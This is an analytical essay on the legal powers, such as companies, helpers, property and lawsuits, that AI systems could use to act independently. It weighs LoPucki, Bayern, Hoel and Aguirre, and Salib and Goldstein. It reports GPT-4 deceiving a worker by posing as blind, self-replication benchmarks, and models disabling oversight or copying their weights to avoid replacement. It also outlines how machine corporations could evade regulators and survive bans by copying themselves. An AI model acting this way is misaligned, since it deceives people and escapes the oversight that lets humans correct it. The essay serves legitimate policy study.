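A company adds a lot to what an AI system can do alone, but little to what it can do through one loyal human helper. A company's main advantage over a helper is that it can go on owning servers and money for decades, while a helper can die, change sides or go to prison. Scholars disagree about how dangerous these powers are, and two argue that giving them to AI systems could make people safer.

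### One willing helper

Bayern argues, in passages that LoPucki quotes, that an entity gives software few new abilities, because software can already do "quite a lot, legally, with a single willing collaborator". For example, an AI system running the storage business without its own company could use a person who will sign whatever it drafts. That person can lease the building, open the bank account and sue the wholesaler. The collaborator can also be a company. Companies already own most AI software, and the people in charge of them can let it make as many decisions as they like.

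In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern adds that an algorithm can direct part of an existing company's business, just as an ordinary contract can. Founders willing to break the law could also, for example, keep a human manager on paper and let the software decide everything, which officials would find very hard to detect.

An algorithm may also come to control a company without anyone planning it. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) warned that useful software could make managers complacent and end up running the company in practice. The programmers might then be the only people with real influence over it, and company law has few rules about programmers.

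Bayern concluded that states should allow at least some experiments with such entities, because waiting for legislation would be too slow and refusing to recognise them would be too restrictive. The book *Autonomous Organizations* argues that companies run by software are "not as scary" as they sound at first.

The argument is convincing about what software can do, but it omits the helper's power to stop helping. In the example, the helper legally owns the business. If the helper has second thoughts, the software has no claim to the money, and if the helper dies, the heirs can sell the servers.

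### A lawful identity

LoPucki begins with software that has neither a company nor a helper. A program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin can commit the crime and receive the payment without any legal identity. But it can use the money only where nobody asks who it is, and it cannot rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheats it.

The program could pretend to be a human, but this involves fraud, and somebody may eventually discover that the person does not exist or is someone else. Business partners also expect to meet the same person more than once. A company avoids both problems because forming one is legal and nobody is surprised when a company sends a different representative to each meeting.

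Software can now imitate a face and a voice on a video call, so a false human identity is more believable than it was when LoPucki wrote in 2018. Using one is still a crime, and it can still be exposed. A company also offers less of an advantage than LoPucki suggests, because opening a bank account usually still requires a responsible human.

More importantly, this part of LoPucki's argument does not answer Bayern. LoPucki has shown that a company is much better than nothing, but not that it is better than a willing helper, who already has a lawful identity and a better one than a new LLC has.

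LoPucki was also concerned about secrecy. Most states formed companies without asking who would own or control them, so the police could not get that information from the state. LoPucki thought a bill requiring companies to identify the people behind them was unlikely to pass. Congress did pass such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

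### What AI agents have obtained so far

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes a safety test, reported by OpenAI in 2023, in which GPT-4 had to get a human to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be a blind person, and the worker helped.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a wider range of skills in RepliBench, published in April 2025. Its 86 tasks covered what an AI system would need to copy itself and survive without human help, including obtaining money and computing power. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The models could rent servers from cloud providers, but they struggled with the identity checks that banks and similar businesses use.

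Those models are now old. By the end of 2025 the Institute had reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The tests used simplified environments, so the results do not show that a model could get past a real bank's fraud department.

AI systems have obtained income more easily than the legal identity needed to own it. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. Its holdings later passed $1 million, after it promoted a joke cryptocurrency that somebody else had made. But the chatbot could not own any of this, and Ayrey set up a nonprofit organisation to look after its assets. Similarly, Andon Market's AI manager relied on the shop's human founders for the lease and the money.

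In both businesses, people supplied the legal identity. That fits LoPucki's view that software lacks a legal identity, and Bayern's point that one cooperative person can supply it.

### Ruthless, hard to deter and easy to copy

LoPucki replies to Bayern that a company with no human in control is more dangerous than one whose human controller cooperates with the software. The first of LoPucki's three reasons is ruthlessness. Unless somebody has programmed the software to have sympathy, it may predict that a plan will hurt people and give that harm no weight, whereas even a very immoral human would refuse to do some things.

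This is a fair point about software with a narrow goal and no other constraints, but it is less clearly true of current AI models, which learn from human writing and which developers train to refuse many harmful requests. Such a model might refuse an order that a criminal would carry out. But the training is imperfect, and a founder with malicious aims could choose a model without it. A human who had promised never to interfere could also break that promise on learning of a plan to kill someone, whereas a company with no humans has nobody inside it who could do that.

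The second reason is that a company run by software risks only the resources it spends. A government can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends or colleagues can apply pressure. Someone who plans an armed attack also risks being shot. LoPucki writes that nobody can deter a software-run company from its goals, only from "particular means of achieving them".

That exception matters because the law mostly regulates means. A fine for fraud leaves a shopkeeper wanting money but makes honest trade a better way to get it. The storage company needs servers and customers, so a court that could take them away would have some influence over its software. The threat fails when the company has little to lose, or when a single act achieves its whole purpose. A founder who had set up a company to carry out one bombing would not care if the state dissolved it afterwards.

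LoPucki suggests that some people would launch companies controlled by an algorithm to avoid liability. They would set a general goal, such as maximising profit, and then give up control. If the software later committed a crime, prosecutors might only be able to prove that the founder had been reckless in launching it. A human accomplice who stays involved does not have this protection.

The remaining reason is that software can form a second company, copy itself onto another server and carry on there if a court closes the first company. A human who wants ten companies has to run them all personally or recruit nine more managers with different loyalties and abilities.

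An AI system can copy itself without forming a company, but a new company adds a separate legal owner for whatever the copy controls. The system can't copy money or buildings. If the storage company divides its $500,000 equally among itself and nine new companies, each has $50,000, and creditors may be able to reverse the transfers.

### Ten copies and ten bans

LoPucki also describes copying as a way to survive new laws. If ten jurisdictions each had a 90% chance of banning companies run by software, a company with a copy in all ten "would expect to survive in one".

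The average is correct, since ten copies with a 10% chance each give an average of one survivor, even if the ten decisions influence one another. But if the aim is for the company to continue somewhere, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one copy survives, which depends heavily on how the decisions are related.

| How the ten jurisdictions decide | Chance that at least one copy survives |
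|---|---|
| Independently of one another | About 65% |
| Together, so that all ban or none does | 10% |
| An 80% chance of a treaty that all ten follow; otherwise each has a 50% chance of a ban | About 20% |
| Exactly one always holds out, and each is equally likely to be the one | 100% |

If each of the ten bans has a 90% chance of passing and the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten pass is about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one fails. Legislatures copy each other, particularly after a disaster, so the chance that at least one fails could be much lower.

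Governments also compete for companies, and this is the better argument for LoPucki's conclusion. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from companies' fees and taxes in the mid-2000s. If nine governments banned companies run by software, a tenth could collect the fees from all those companies. Copying would be unnecessary if the company could wait to see which government still allowed it and then move there.

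However, survival in one place is worth much less if the other places ban such companies from both forming and doing business there.

### The Rights Monster

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) update these worries in *The Rights Monster*. They distinguish natural personhood, which humans have because of what they are, from juristic personhood, which the law gives to organisations because it is useful. They trace the distinction to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, who accepted that a monastery could have rights, but of a different kind from a human's because it had no soul.

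A machine corporation is a company run only by AI. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, describes it as a shortcut, because the AI "inherits" rights that companies have won over several hundred years. This is largely right for property and contracts, but too sweeping for rights that courts have justified by pointing to the people in a company, such as religious freedom and, to some extent, free speech.

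Hoel and Aguirre also fear that granting AI systems almost any right would lead towards more, until humans lost control. They argue that people sympathise with AI systems more readily than with companies, and that AI systems can argue for their own rights. This is a prediction about politics, however, and legislatures have refused companies many rights even though companies gained constitutional ones over more than a century. Several states have already moved to deny AI personhood.

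Their account of how machine corporations could resist regulation is more concrete. In the scenario that Markovic summarises, thousands of companies register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits organisations run partly through software, and do business in the United States or Europe. They flood the courts to protect one another. While the courts are busy, the company under investigation moves whatever it can to its sister companies, and the group forms new companies to hold it. Since no human controls any of these companies, the regulator can threaten nothing worse than a fine or dissolution.

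Human criminals already hide money in chains of companies. Software would manage those chains faster and more cheaply. It could move cryptocurrency within minutes, perhaps before a judge had read the request to freeze it, but it could not move a building. The scenario is therefore most worrying when the companies are online businesses with few physical assets.

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have a responsible human in control, create a national register linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, and ban AI reasoning that people cannot read. International standards against money laundering could cut non-compliant companies off from the banks.

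The requirement for a human would probably have its greatest effect on copying. Ten thousand companies would need ten thousand people, or one person's name would appear ten thousand times, which an official could easily spot. The requirement would do less to limit ruthlessness if the person never looked at what the software was doing.

Requiring a responsible human would restore the threat of prison, but only if that person could stop the software. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies from another, or how to prevent people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. Nominee directors already take money to act as stand-ins.

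### Could these powers make AI systems safer?

Salib and Goldstein take the danger of conflict just as seriously but recommend nearly the opposite. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans, can plan ahead, and have goals that differ somewhat from ours. They think such systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them.

Today the law treats an AI system as its owner's property. If the system's goals match the owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would match by 80%, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. A system that can plan ahead would anticipate this and have reason to resist, because it could not achieve its current goals after being switched off or retrained. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which researchers told AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models then tried to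 disable their oversight, or copied what they took to be their own weights to another server.

The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, but both would be better off at peace. The numbers are invented to illustrate this structure, and the humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
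| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The humans do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. They get 4 instead of 3 if the AI keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. The same is true of the AI, so both sides attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace.

A peace treaty between humans and an AI would not help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side could not sue. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little if it already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off is also unreliable, because it benefits the AI at humans' expense, and humans cannot credibly promise to respect it as AI systems become more capable.

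Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI system might help cure a disease in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and a long series of them could be worth a lot. Suppose future trade is worth another 5 to each side, but only if both keep the peace. Mutual peace is then worth 8 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 4 to the attacker, so neither side gains by attacking first.

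The AI also has to be able to keep what it earns, so Salib and Goldstein add property rights and the right to sue for harm. Once it has something to lose, fines can influence it. This doesn't necessarily contradict LoPucki, because Salib and Goldstein are comparing an AI system that owns property with one that owns nothing. LoPucki compares a company run by software with one run by a human, who can go to prison. Gaining property could make an AI system easier to deter but still leave it harder to deter than a human.

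### What would make the bargain fail

Even in the version with trade, attacking is the better response to an attack, because it yields 1 rather than 0. Peace therefore lasts only while each side believes the other will keep it, and a false alarm could end it.

The AI also has to gain more from trade than from taking over. If it could get 8 from trade but 10 from taking over, because it would then control all the land and electricity, trade would not deter it. Salib and Goldstein exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity, since these might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking.

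They argue that humans could stay useful for longer than many people expect, even to AI systems that are better at everything. Suppose an AI system's computing time earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and it would need an hour to guide a robot through replacing a hard drive. Paying a technician $30 to do it is cheaper, even if the technician is slower. This is a good reason to expect trade to continue, but a weaker reason to expect peace. The technician's wage could fall as robots became cheaper, and the AI might value the technician's share of the electricity more than the work.

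If both sides expect human labour to lose its value in five years, they can also foresee that the peace will then become less stable. Whichever side expects to be weaker at that point has a reason to attack earlier.

Finally, the AI has to expect its rights to last. Salib and Goldstein can reply that humans would want to keep profitable trade going, whereas an AI's right not to be switched off gives humans nothing in return. But a legislature may not act in humanity's long-term interest, and even the Delaware draft law would be temporary.

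Most companies run by software would not provide this bargain anyway, because the profits belong to human owners, who can usually replace the software. The owners, not the AI, would have something to lose. A memberless company whose software decides how to spend its money comes closer to what Salib and Goldstein want, and is also the kind that worries LoPucki most.

### The same business, three ways

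Suppose an AI system aims to run the storage business for 20 years and spend the profits on a cause. It could do this through a company that no human controls, through a human helper, or without either.

| What the business needs | Its own company | A human helper | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and spend bitcoin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a bank account | Only if a suitable person takes responsibility | Yes, in the helper's name | Only by fraud |
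| Own a building | Yes | Yes, but it belongs to the helper | No |
| Sue a supplier | Yes, through a lawyer | Yes, in the helper's name | No |
| Continue after a particular person leaves | Yes, if it can find a replacement | Only if it finds another helper and keeps the assets | Yes, while it can pay for servers |
| What the state can threaten | Fines, seizure and dissolution | The same financial penalties, and prison for the helper | Seizing its money or deleting the software |

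The power to own property adds the most. Without it, an AI system can use a building through a human helper, but only while the helper is willing. A company can own the building itself and replace anyone it hires. The power to sue also reduces the system's reliance on goodwill, because suppliers have a reason to be honest if the company can recover its money from them.

An AI system can sometimes buy services without the power to make contracts. A provider that takes payment in advance may rent server space to software without asking who is behind the account. The software needs an enforceable contract mainly when the provider fails to deliver, and then somebody has to be able to sue.

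A company may add almost nothing when software can achieve a goal quickly and online. LoPucki accepts that algorithms without legal entities could already shut down computer systems and publish stolen secrets. Forming a company for such an attack would only create records for investigators to follow. A company's powers are more useful for slow projects that depend on the cooperation of strangers, such as building up wealth or influencing elections over many years.

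An AI system could also combine the methods. If a human formed the company, gave it money and left, the software would need a committed helper for a few days instead of 20 years. It could then hire people for particular tasks, although whoever took responsibility for its bank account could still refuse to cooperate.
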